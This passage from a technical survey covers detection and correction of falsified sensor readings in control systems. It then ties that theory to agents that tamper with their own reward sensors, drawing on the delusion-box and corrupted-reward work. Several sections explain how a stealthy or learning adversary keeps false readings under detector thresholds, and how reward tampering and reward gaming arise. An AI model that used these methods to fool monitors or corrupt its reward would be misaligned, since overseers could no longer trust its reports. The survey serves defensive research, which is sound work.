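Pasqualetti and colleagues give a larger example, a grid with three generators and six buses. Unknown signals enter at two buses, and the only instruments measure the first generator's angle and speed. Every path from those buses to the instruments runs through that generator's speed, so the two signals don't have separate paths. In a simulation, the other two generators became unstable while the first one's readings stayed normal. Measuring the voltage angle at another bus instead of the generator's speed creates the missing path.

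With the improved layout, the grid still has four invariant zeros, so some hidden motion remains possible if the starting state is unknown. All four zeros have negative real parts, so in this continuous-time model the hidden motion dies away.

The path condition always holds for an adversary that falsifies only sensors, because each false signal has a direct path to its own reading. A detector with an exact model and a known starting state could predict every reading and catch any deviation. In practice, small errors in the flow meters accumulate, and eventually the detector can no longer determine the tank's level without the gauge. The path condition matters most for an agent that can also act on the plant in unmeasured ways, such as by opening an unmetered valve.

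### How many false sensors are too many

Comparing two gauges on a tank can show that one is false, but not which one. Adding a third gauge makes it possible to identify the false one, provided at most one is false and noise is negligible. If the three read 1.00 m, 1.00 m and 1.50 m, the third must be false, because if it were correct, the other two would both be false.

The sensors can be of different kinds, as long as each one, together with the model, determines the state. For a weight on a spring, a position sensor alone is enough, because the model gives the speed from successive positions. A speed sensor alone is also enough, because changes in speed show how far the spring has stretched.

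| Sensors, each sufficient alone | False sensors a detector can always notice | False sensors it can always identify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system $s$-sparse observable if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any $s$ sensors are removed. Their general rule is that when up to $s$ sensors may be false, the readings determine the state uniquely if and only if the system is $2s$-sparse observable.

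The factor of two comes from rival explanations. One candidate state may require $s$ sensors to be false, and another may require a different $s$. If the two states give different readings on no more than $2s$ sensors, each can explain away half of the differences, and the data fit both. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, had already expressed this as a count. Over a window of $T$ steps, recovery is possible if and only if

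$$\bigl|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz)\,\cup\,\mathrm{supp}(CAz)\,\cup\dots\cup\,\mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\bigr| > 2s$$

for every nonzero $z$. Here $z$ is the difference between two candidate starting states, and the left side counts the sensors on which they would give different readings at some point in the window. A window as long as the number of state variables is enough, and waiting longer does not raise the number of false sensors that a detector can correct.

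The count cannot exceed the number of sensors, $p$, so recovery is possible only if $s$ is less than $p/2$. When half or more of the sensors give false readings, recovery would require determining the state with no sensors left.

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) compares the rule to an error-correcting code, in which valid messages differ in enough places for a receiver to repair a damaged one. Suppose $\theta$ is the largest number for which the state can still be determined after any $\theta$ sensors are removed. A detector can then flag an attack on up to $\theta$ sensors, but can correct it only if fewer than $(\theta+1)/2$ are false. In the paper's example, any two of five sensors determine the state, so $\theta$ is 3 and only one false sensor can be corrected, but two are false. One reading fits two candidate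 states, two readings fit only the first state, and the other two fit only the second. Either pair could be the false one, even though three of the five sensors are untampered.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems allow recovery from any number of false sensors below half, which is the maximum possible. "Almost all" is measured over every way of filling the system's matrices with numbers, but real plants have many entries that are exactly zero, so the result may not apply to them. For example, two unconnected tanks with two gauges each have four sensors, so the general result suggests that a detector could correct one false reading. In fact it can correct none, because if the two gauges on one tank disagree, the gauges on the other tank can't show which one is wrong.

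They also show that a suitable feedback law can often raise the number to the maximum. However, this requires a local controller with direct access to the true state. If a learned agent is the controller, the remedy depends on the component suspected of tampering.

Recovery also takes a lot of computation. Finding how many false sensors a plant can tolerate may mean testing every subset of its sensors, and a plant with 20 sensors has more than a million subsets. The best possible decoder looks for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data, but no efficient general method is known for this problem. Fawzi and colleagues propose an efficient substitute that minimises the total size of the errors rather than the number of false sensors, but it works only under a stricter condition.

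### A claim to go beyond one half

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, claims that recovery is possible even when half or more of the sensors are false, as long as the system is $s$-sparse observable. Earlier proofs required $2s$-sparse observability. Liu argues that this was too cautious, because the earlier authors assumed a fixed set of false sensors but let rival explanations involve up to $2s$ sensors in total, while Liu allows only $s$.

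The set of tampered sensors can be fixed and still be unknown to the detector. Two explanations may attribute the false readings to different sets of sensors, each fixed for the whole record, and both may fit the data. Limiting all the explanations to the same $s$ sensors therefore assumes that the suspect sensors are known to the detector.

Liu proves that, under the weaker condition, the true state appears somewhere in a list of candidates. The method tries every possible set of $s$ false sensors and calculates the state from the rest, so one of the answers must be right. Liu concedes that the list alone doesn't show which one. One method for choosing leaves out an additional sensor each time and looks for an answer that recurs. Another keeps only the answers that continue to obey the plant's equations at later steps.

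The search for a recurring answer can fail when false readings agree with one another. If two correct gauges on a tank read 1.00 m and two false ones read 1.30 m and 1.70 m, only 1.00 m recurs, and the search works. If both false gauges read 1.50 m, both values recur and there is no way to choose between them. Liu's main numerical example resembles the first case. Four of the six sensors have large errors, two nearly constant and two oscillating, but their readings do not agree on any wrong state, and both methods recover the true one.

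Liu states the conditions under which coordinated false readings defeat these methods and considers them "very hard" to meet, partly because the adversary would need exact knowledge of the detector's matrices. The one-half limit is a statement about the worst case, so it does not depend on how hard that case is to bring about. Liu also gives a counting condition that guarantees success even in the worst case:

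$$\binom{q}{s+\tau} < 2\binom{q-s}{\tau}$$

where $q$ is the number of sensors and $\tau$ the number of additional sensors left out. Once half of the sensors are false, this inequality cannot hold for any allowed $\tau$. In Liu's own example, with one additional sensor left out, it would require 6 to be less than 4.

The one-half limit therefore still applies. Liu's methods do help against independent faults, because sensors that fail independently are unlikely to indicate the same wrong state. They may also work against a crude tampering agent, but they offer no guarantee against one that makes its false readings consistent.

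### When the assumptions fail

*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, October 2026), a survey, treats both recovery theorems as established and repeats the one-half limit. It regards the theory of offline estimation, which works on a stored batch of readings, as settled. Online estimation, which updates its estimate with each new reading, is still open. Even for false readings that stay constant, researchers have proved convergence for one leading family of online methods only on plants with periodic behaviour, and whether it converges on others is unknown. Researchers have not fully analysed the effects of noise or satisfactorily extended the methods to nonlinear systems, and they are still studying whether online methods remain stable when the falsification changes arbitrarily.

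The survey also covers the case where $A$ has an eigenvalue of 1, as it does for the balanced tank. The readings are then not enough to distinguish a constant falsification from the state unless the number of false sensors is limited. Power grids can have the same property, as the 14-bus model does.

Linearity matters most for the test based on zero dynamics. In a nonlinear plant, two runs with identical readings are still indistinguishable, but the difference between them no longer obeys the plant's equations, so the matrix test does not apply. The proof that test signals are useless also fails, so such signals can sometimes help the detector. Suppose the tank's sides slope outward, so that its surface area is 2 m² at a depth of 1.00 m and 2.4 m² at 1.20 m. Adding 48 litres raises the water by about 24 mm at the lower depth but about 20 mm at the higher one. An operator who pumps in a known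 amount can therefore expose a gauge with a constant offset of 20 cm. The counting rule depends less on linearity. Mishra and colleagues show that it also holds for noiseless nonlinear systems if sparse observability is redefined for them, although checking that property may be much harder.

False readings that the real plant could have produced without tampering are undetectable, however accurate the detector's model is. But the guarantee that a detector will notice all other false readings requires an exact model. If the model has errors, the detector needs a threshold, and a falsification can be stealthy, meaning that its trace is too small to cross that threshold. The proofs also assume that the adversary knows the plant perfectly. An adversary that first has to learn a model of the plant may fail to find an undetectable falsification even where one exists.

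Noise has a similar effect, but the theory can limit the damage. Lee and colleagues prove that if noise stays within a known bound and no residual exceeds a certain threshold, any remaining falsification is smaller than a calculable limit. For three gauges with noise of up to 1 cm, at most one of them false, their formulas give a threshold of about 1.7 cm and a limit of about 5.5 cm. Mishra and colleagues treat Gaussian noise, which has no fixed bound. If the system is $2s$-sparse observable and the record is long enough, their method very probably keeps the average estimation error close to what the least favourable set of honest sensors would allow. Errors of a few centimetres may not matter for running a tank, but they matter more if the agent is rewarded whenever the gauge passes a certain mark, because a falsification well within the limit could be enough to earn the reward.

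Both recovery theorems also assume that the set of false sensors stays the same. Fawzi and colleagues justify this on the grounds that an attacker needs time to gain control of a sensor and is unlikely to give it up afterwards. The argument is weaker for a learned agent that already has access to several sensors, or a robot that can walk from one to the next. If an agent falsifies five sensors in turn, one per step, all five will have given false readings after five steps. A method that needs a window of that length then has no sensor that gave true readings throughout, and the theorems no longer guarantee recovery. Switching between sensors doesn't help the agent if they are redundant enough to reveal the state from a single instant, as three gauges on one tank are.

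The proofs depend most on the assumed bound on the number of false sensors. If two of three gauges falsely read 1.50 m, a detector that assumes at most one is false will reject the correct one and estimate 1.50 m. The theorems do not establish the bound, which has to come from knowledge of what the adversary can reach. Physical distance between sensors may justify it for an outsider who has to break into them one at a time. It is harder to justify if all the readings pass through one computer or cable that the agent can alter, since a single act of tampering could then falsify them all. Proofs about corrupted rewards rely on a similar majority condition. The protected rotor angle needs no such bound, because the adversary cannot reach that sensor and it is sufficient by itself to determine the state.

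## Proofs about an adversary that knows or learns the model

A detection threshold that allows for noise also lets some falsification go undetected. Several proofs show how much harm this falsification can do. Some assume the adversary knows the plant's equations, and others assume it has to learn them by watching the plant run.

### How far a stealthy falsification can mislead an observer

Written in terms of the residual, and leaving noise aside, the tank's estimation error is

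$$e(k+1) = A\,e(k) - K\,r(k)$$

The only constraint on a stealthy falsification is that it must keep $r(k)$ within the threshold. With the same gain of 0.5 and threshold of 0.05 m as before, the error in the balanced tank, where $A$ is 1, can grow by 2.5 cm at every step without limit. In the tank that drains faster when it is fuller, $A$ is 0.9, so a tenth of the error disappears at each step and the total cannot exceed 25 cm. Halving the threshold would halve that limit, but in the balanced tank it would only make the error grow half as fast.

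Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, prove that every linear plant behaves in one of these two ways. Their adversary knows the plant's equations, can falsify certain sensors and may also add inputs of its own. It can cause unlimited error if and only if, for some matrix $Q$, there is an error $v$ with

$$(A + B_a Q)\,v = \lambda v, \qquad |\lambda| \ge 1, \qquad C v \in \mathrm{span}(\Gamma)$$

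and the adversary's signals can produce $v$ starting from no error at all. As before, $B_a$ is the adversary's effect on the plant, while $\Gamma$ marks the sensors it can falsify. The conditions on $\lambda$ mean that the error persists or grows, as in some zero dynamics, and the condition on $Cv$ means that only falsifiable sensors would show it. The threshold does not appear, because in a linear plant a smaller falsification leaves a proportionally smaller trace. If no such $v$ exists, the error can never exceed a fixed multiple of the threshold.

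One example amounts to a vehicle on a straight track with a position sensor and a speed sensor. If only the speed sensor is false, the error has a limit, because the true position readings keep correcting the estimate. If only the position sensor is false, the error can grow without limit, because the speed sensor shows how far the vehicle has moved but not where it started, so small discrepancies add up. If both sensors are false and the adversary can also push the vehicle, the error can grow without changing the residual.

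Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a simpler condition for an adversary that falsifies only sensors. With a suitable observer gain, the error stays bounded if any part of the state that cannot be determined from the sensors that the adversary has not falsified decays on its own. They also show that the choice of controller affects the damage, because two controllers that issue identical commands when all readings are true can draw the same information from different sensors and so respond differently to a false one. Their method searches for the version that minimizes a stealthy adversary's reach. It doesn't need duplicate sensors, but the sensors must measure quantities that are related through the plant's dynamics, such as position and speed.

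### False alarms against worst-case harm

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms, but it also lets the adversary shift the residual further at the same risk of an alarm. In *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022) calculate exactly which shifts keep the chance of an alarm at each step at or below a fixed level that the adversary will accept, for a chi-squared test with Gaussian noise.

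Suppose the tank's residual has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the adversary accepts a 5 percent chance of an alarm per reading. If the threshold gives 1 percent false alarms, the adversary can shift the residual by about 1.9 cm. In the draining tank, this limits the error it can add to the estimate to about 9 cm. If the operator cuts false alarms to 0.1 percent, the shift rises to 3.3 cm and the limit to about 16 cm. But at 360 readings an hour, a 5 percent chance produces about 18 alarms an hour, which an operator would probably notice. To stay undetected for longer, the adversary has to use a smaller shift.

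These figures depend on the noise being Gaussian. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) gives a threshold that keeps false alarms within an acceptable rate when the noise's covariance is known but its distribution is not. The threshold is the number of sensors divided by that rate. For two sensors and a rate of 5 percent, it is 40, compared with 5.99 for Gaussian noise.

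They tested both thresholds in 100,000 simulated trials for each kind of noise:

| Threshold | False alarms, Gaussian noise | False alarms, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5.99 (assumes Gaussian noise) | 5% | 29.81% |
| 40 (any noise of known covariance) | 0% | 0.83% |

The figure of 29.81 percent is probably too high for the heavy tails alone to explain. The noise they describe, a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, should push the chi-squared statistic above 5.99 only about 6 percent of the time if its covariance is what the detector assumes. The simulated noise may therefore have been larger than intended. The drawback of the safer threshold doesn't depend on that figure. The statistic grows with the square of the residual, so a threshold of 40 lets through a residual about 2.6 times as large as a threshold of 5.99 does. Renganathan and colleagues confirm that a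 stealthy adversary can then drive the plant to a wider range of states.

### When every input and output may be corrupt

Griffioen and colleagues then consider the worst case, in which the adversary knows the plant's equations and can alter every command and reading. Such an adversary can change the plant's state while keeping the distribution of the readings exactly as it is in normal operation, so the useful question is how long the plant stays safe.

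A plant cannot change state instantly, and its actuators have limits. If the pump can raise the tank's level by at most 20 cm per step and the tank overflows 1 m above its normal level, even an adversary in full control needs five steps, or 50 seconds. Griffioen and colleagues extend this reasoning to any linear plant with limited actuators. They use a measure of the plant's distance from its normal state, scaled so that normal operation stays at or below 1. After $k$ steps, of which $T_a$ were under stealthy attack, the part of this distance that the adversary can influence is at most

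$$\max\bigl(1,\; \gamma_a^{\,T_a}\,\gamma^{\,k-T_a}\bigr)$$

where $\gamma_a$ is the growth factor for a step under attack and $\gamma$ the factor for a step without one. They treat random noise separately, so the final guarantee is that the plant stays safe with a chosen probability.

Suppose the distance grows by 10 percent in each step under attack and shrinks by 5 percent in each trusted step. If the plant is safe up to a distance of 4, it can withstand 14 steps of attack and then needs about 26 trusted steps to recover. The operator can create trusted steps by, for example, regularly reloading a clean copy of the control software. The bound is deliberately cautious, so a real plant may last longer. However, in these equations $\gamma$ can be below 1 only if the plant settles by itself, which the draining tank does but the balanced tank does not.

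### An adversary that learns by watching

Perfect knowledge of a plant is a strong assumption. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, replace it with a period of observation. Their simplest plant has one state variable:

$$X_{k+1} = a\,X_k + U_k + W_k$$

Here $X_k$ is the state, which the sensor reports exactly, $U_k$ is the command and $W_k$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The controller knows $a$. The adversary knows the form of the equation and the noise variance but not $a$. For $L$ steps it only watches the states and commands, from which it computes an estimate $\hat a$. It then takes over both channels, sending its own commands to the plant and false readings to the controller. It generates these readings by simulating the plant's response to the controller's commands, with $\hat a$ in place of $a$.

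The controller looks for deception with a variance test. It subtracts the predicted value from each reading, squares the result and averages over the whole record. In honest operation, the average should be close to $\sigma^2$, and the controller sounds an alarm if it differs from $\sigma^2$ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. An invented reading $V_k$ contributes a residual of $\tilde W_k + (\hat a - a)V_k$, where $\tilde W_k$ is simulated noise. As the record grows, the average therefore approaches

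$$\sigma^2 + (\hat a - a)^2 P$$

where $P$ is the mean square of the invented readings. The deception succeeds if the error in $\hat a$ is smaller than $\sqrt{\delta/P}$, and otherwise fails.

The remaining question is how likely the adversary is to get that close. Khojasteh and colleagues prove that if it uses least squares, a standard method of fitting a model to data, its chance of success is at least

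$$1 - \frac{2}{(1+\delta/P)^{L/2}}$$

This lower bound holds whatever rule the controller uses to choose its commands, provided $P$ is finite. In one of the paper's examples, $\delta/P$ is 0.11. The bound is negative, and so gives no information, until the adversary has watched for 14 steps. The chance is at least 30 percent after 20 steps, 75 percent after 40 and 99 percent after 100.

They also prove an upper bound, which applies to any method of learning. It assumes that $a$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between $-R$ and $R$, and averages over those values. The chance of success is at most

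$$\frac{I + 1}{\log_2\bigl(R/\sqrt{\delta/P}\,\bigr)}$$

where $I$ is the information, in bits, that the $L$ observed steps give about $a$. More observation raises $I$ and loosens the bound, whereas greater initial uncertainty about the plant tightens it. In the same example, $R$ is 0.9. The bound is then 69 percent with no observation at all, and it passes 100 percent once the adversary has learned half a bit. A blind guess of zero would succeed only 37 percent of the time, so the upper bound is much too loose here to reassure a defender. Khojasteh and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the two bounds and expect that narrower assumptions would reduce it.

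In simulations, the adversary succeeded more often the longer it observed, and almost always after 400 steps. An adversary that learned from 8 steps did better than one that replayed a 20-step recording. For a plant with two state variables, learning from 40 steps did better than replaying 50. With several state variables, the lower bound also requires commands that move every part of the plant, since the adversary can't learn about parts that never move. Khojasteh and colleagues have no upper bound for that case.

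Secret test signals fail against this adversary because it sees every command and can simulate the plant's response. In simulation, adding random signals to the commands lowered the adversary's success, but Khojasteh and colleagues warn that strong random signals can also speed up its learning.

### How long the deception can last

The variance test in these results has a fixed tolerance, which favours the adversary. In the example with the two bounds, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.16 and the tolerance is 0.1, so the controller accepts any average up to 0.26. An honest plant's average gets closer to $\sigma^2$ as the record lengthens. The controller could therefore keep tightening the tolerance and would eventually catch any adversary whose estimate was not exact, so the important question is how long detection would take.

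Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, answer this for plants with any number of state variables and for any detection method. Each invented reading gives the controller a little evidence. For a plant with one state variable, the average amount per step is

$$C = \frac{(\hat a - a)^2 P}{2\sigma^2}$$

and the expected time to a confident decision is about $\ln(1/\epsilon)/C$ steps, where $\epsilon$ sets the error rate that the controller will accept. The formula becomes accurate as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. No test can be substantially faster, and a sequential test that adds up the evidence achieves this time.

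Suppose $\hat a$ is wrong by 0.1, the mean square of the readings is four times the noise variance, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. Detection then takes about 230 steps, or 38 minutes at one reading every 10 seconds. Halving the adversary's error makes detection take four times as long, about two and a half hours, but usually requires about four times as much data. The time an adversary can stay hidden therefore grows roughly in proportion to the time it spent watching. Rangi and colleagues prove this proportionality for a broad class of learning methods.

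The controller can detect the adversary sooner by driving the plant harder, because larger readings magnify the effect of the adversary's error. For controllers that meet a certain technical condition, Rangi and colleagues prove that the minimum energy needed in the commands is inversely proportional to the target detection time. Because the adversary could stop watching and take over at any moment, the controller would have to use that much energy all the time.

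If the adversary's model is exact, $C$ is zero and the wait is infinite. Rangi and colleagues conclude that the invented readings then mimic the plant perfectly, and the controller cannot detect the adversary. This depends on the adversary supplying every reading. A sensor it could not reach would still measure the real plant, which the adversary is driving away from the state shown by the invented readings.

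### A controller with learned values and no model

In all these proofs the defender knows the plant's equations, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning may never have been given them. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) gives a test for such a controller. The "agent" in that paper is the controller, which is defending against tampering by an outsider.

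The plant has a finite number of states and actions. For each state $x$ and action $u$, the controller has learned a value $\hat Q(x,u)$, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking $u$ in $x$ and acting optimally afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, which is less than 1. The proof assumes that, with high probability, no learned value is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, and that $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero with more training. The adversary watches the plant, estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, then reports invented states that follow those estimates.

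The test relies on the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. At each step the controller computes

$$d = \hat Q(x,u) - r - \gamma\,\hat V(x')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $x'$ the next reported state and $\hat V(x')$ the value of the best action there. This is a residual like the others, except that the prediction is of value rather than of a sensor reading. The controller averages $d$ separately for each pair of state and action, ignores pairs it has rarely seen, and sounds an alarm if the largest average exceeds $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$.

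In honest operation, every average eventually stays within that limit. With invented states, each average also contains a drift caused by the adversary's errors. Let $\Phi$ be the smallest such drift over all pairs. The test detects the adversary without false alarms, with high probability as the record grows, if

$$\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\,\epsilon$$

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition, because it requires the controller to know its values more accurately than the adversary knows the plant. They prove that this test needs the condition for its guarantee to hold however the controller acts. A weaker condition might be enough for a controller that visits more revealing pairs, or for a different test. If the adversary tampers only part of the time, the drift shrinks in proportion, and the condition becomes harder to meet.

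The test also misses errors that do not affect value. Suppose a controller assigns the same value to water 10 cm above the set point and water 10 cm below it. Invented readings that report one level as the other would cause no drift, although a check against a model of the water would reveal them immediately.

Rani and Franceschetti prove that, for any detector, the controller's training must grow at least in proportion to the adversary's observation time, and that their test achieves this proportion. The constant of proportionality scales with $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.4 to 0.9 multiplies the training needed by about 400. Their experiment used $\gamma = 0.4$ on a random walk with 11 states and three actions. In 1,000 trials for each combination of training and observation times, a roughly straight line separated the combinations where detection usually succeeded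 from those where it usually failed, as the proof predicts. They leave continuous states and neural networks to future work.

### What a trained agent shares with these adversaries

None of these papers considers an agent that falsifies its own readings for reward, so any comparison is an inference from their assumptions. The closest similarity is long interaction with the plant. The outsider in Khojasteh and colleagues' simulations needed a few hundred steps, whereas an agent in training may take millions and can try its own actions. If the defender's model comes from a shorter record of the same plant, the agent may have the advantage that Rani and Franceschetti require. But the agent may still lack an accurate model, because it can learn which actions earn reward without being able to predict a whole stream of readings.

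The agent may also not control every channel. The learning adversaries supply all the readings, and the result about perfect imitation depends on that. An agent that can jam the tank's float but can't touch the flow meters is much weaker, and the previous section's limits on how many sensors may be false apply to it instead.

Khojasteh and colleagues' adversary simulates the plant to avoid an alarm. A learned agent need not intend to deceive, because training that penalises alarms can make its false readings stealthy anyway. The bounds on stealthy error would still hold, because they cover every falsification that stays within the threshold, whatever produced it.

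The largest difference is that the controller in the learning papers is honest and looks for an intruder, whereas a tampering agent is itself the controller. Its learned values therefore cannot serve as the reference for Rani and Franceschetti's test, because if it learned them while its readings were false, the false readings would agree with them. The reference has to come from a separate model or controller trained on readings that the agent could not alter.

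## Proofs and arguments about agents rewarded by their own sensors

The adversaries in the proofs so far are outsiders, and the equations don't include their reasons for falsifying a reading. AI safety researchers have studied agents that have a reason to tamper with their own sensors, because their reward comes through those sensors. Some researchers have examined when such an agent would tamper and whether it could still learn what its designers wanted. Others have tried to remove the reason to tamper, or to recognise tampering from how an AI system predicts the results of its plans.

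### An agent that can write its own observations

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d$ for the box. The world sends an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first the program passes observations through unchanged. The agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed.

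Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in what they maximise:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of the observation | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judged from observations | Yes, once the box can produce the right observations faster than real work can |
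| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of explanations of the world it can rule out | Not consistently, because its own program's output teaches it nothing about the world outside |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least $p$, since the maximum reward is 1. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

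$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, while one that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91 percent sure.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, and the one about the knowledge-seeking agent is the least secure. Their argument for it covers only an agent that already knows how the world works, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the result may depend on the box being unable to produce truly random observations. Few people want an agent whose only aim is to learn. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, calls the knowledge-seeking agent too specialised and looks for a remedy for agents with ordinary tasks.

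The agents also differ in how much evidence of tampering they leave. The reinforcement-learning agent can change the reward and leave its other observations true, so comparing the reward with those observations could expose the change. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they no longer see the real environment. But the reinforcement-learning agent could also rewrite all its observations if an alarm would reduce its reward. It would then resemble the adversary that supplies every reading, and a detector that received its data through the box would have no true readings to compare.

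### True reward and observed reward

A box that can show anything is an extreme case. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use a more general model in which rewards may be false in some states of the world and true in others. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which reflects what the designers want. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

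$$\hat R(s) = C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr)$$

In an uncorrupted state, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum, so $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. The same model covers a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Nobody had tampered with a sensor, but the score no longer matched what the designers wanted.

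Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the difference between the true reward an agent collects and the most that an agent with full knowledge of the world could collect. Their first theorem shows that if an agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it collects $t-G$ in the second. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least true reward that any agent could collect in the first world. The agent's regret there is $M-G$. In the mirror world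 the best possible total is $t-m$, so the agent's regret is $G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is at least $(M-m)/2$.

An undetectable falsification works in the same way, because two different histories of the plant could produce the same readings. The robot in the shower cannot rule out that the shower's reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is false. Everitt and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, because without any limit on corruption the observed reward carries no information about the true one.

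### Knowing that some rewards are false

Suppose an agent knows that at most $q$ states are corrupt, can reach any state and stay there, and operates in an environment where high true rewards are common. If it treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise true reward, one might expect it to do well.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in some worlds that meet all these conditions, its average regret per step still approaches $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that the designers have not made safe. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that maximises observed reward does equally badly.

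Two corrupt states are enough to mislead the correcting agent. After visiting every state, the agent settles in the one that looks best under its prior beliefs. Everitt and colleagues then construct a second world with the same observed rewards, in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The agent makes the same choice in this world and never discovers its mistake, because a corrupt state gives the same false reward on every visit.

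This is a worst case, in which the corrupt states are where they do the most harm. Choosing states at random offers some protection. A quantilising agent explores, lists the states whose observed reward exceeds a chosen level, and picks one at random. Under the same favourable conditions, Everitt and colleagues prove that its average regret is at most $1-(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|})^2$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06.

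They also ran a small test on a grid with one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and up to four real goals worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goals, it averaged about 0.01 in true reward, while quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With one goal, the quantilising agents' averages fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, although a random choice between the two high-reward tiles should give about 0.45. Quantilising makes tampering less likely when there are many honest ways to earn a high reward, but it does not identify the tampering.

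### Checking one state's reward from another

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation that could contradict a false reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state receives a report about the reward of another. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen how much reward showering should give. A report may be false if the agent receives it in a corrupt state, whichever state the report is about.

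Their positive theorem guarantees that an agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- the agent can receive reports about it in a safe state, one that the designers have ensured is not corrupt; or
- the agent can receive reports about it in more than $2q$ states, of which at most $q$ are corrupt.

A report received in a safe state is always right. Otherwise the agent takes a majority vote, in which at most $q$ reports are false and at least $q+1$ are true and agree with one another.

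The paper's smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. Each pair below gives the reward of state 1 and then of state 2, with a question mark where the agent receives no report:

| Type of feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

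With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the report in either state could still be false, and the agent can rule out only (1, 0).

The theorem requires reports on each state from more than $2q$ states, which means more than two when $q$ is 1. The example has reports from only two, but it succeeds because they agree. If they had disagreed about state 1, the agent would have known that one report was false but not which one, as happens when two gauges on a tank disagree.

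The theorem guarantees learning in a finite time, but that time may be very long. The proof relies on random exploration. For a world with 100 states, four actions and at most 10 steps on average between any two states, its upper limit on the learning time is about $4\times10^{19}$ steps. An agent that explored sensibly would need far fewer, but the theorem gives no figure for that case.

Everitt and colleagues also consider which training methods could meet the conditions. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets them only if no state is corrupt. Careful human evaluations can meet them if the agent receives the evaluations in a safe place such as the laboratory. Stories about how people behave can also meet them, because an agent can hear stories in many different states. Watching a supervisor act is a borderline case, since the supervisor's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

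### How far the likeness to sensors goes

This majority condition resembles $2s$-sparse observability, the condition for correcting $s$ false sensors. Both include a factor of two because rival explanations can involve different false sources. A safe state, like the generator angle that the operator protects in the power-grid example, provides a source known to be true, which makes a vote unnecessary. In both cases, the limit on the number of false sources is an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

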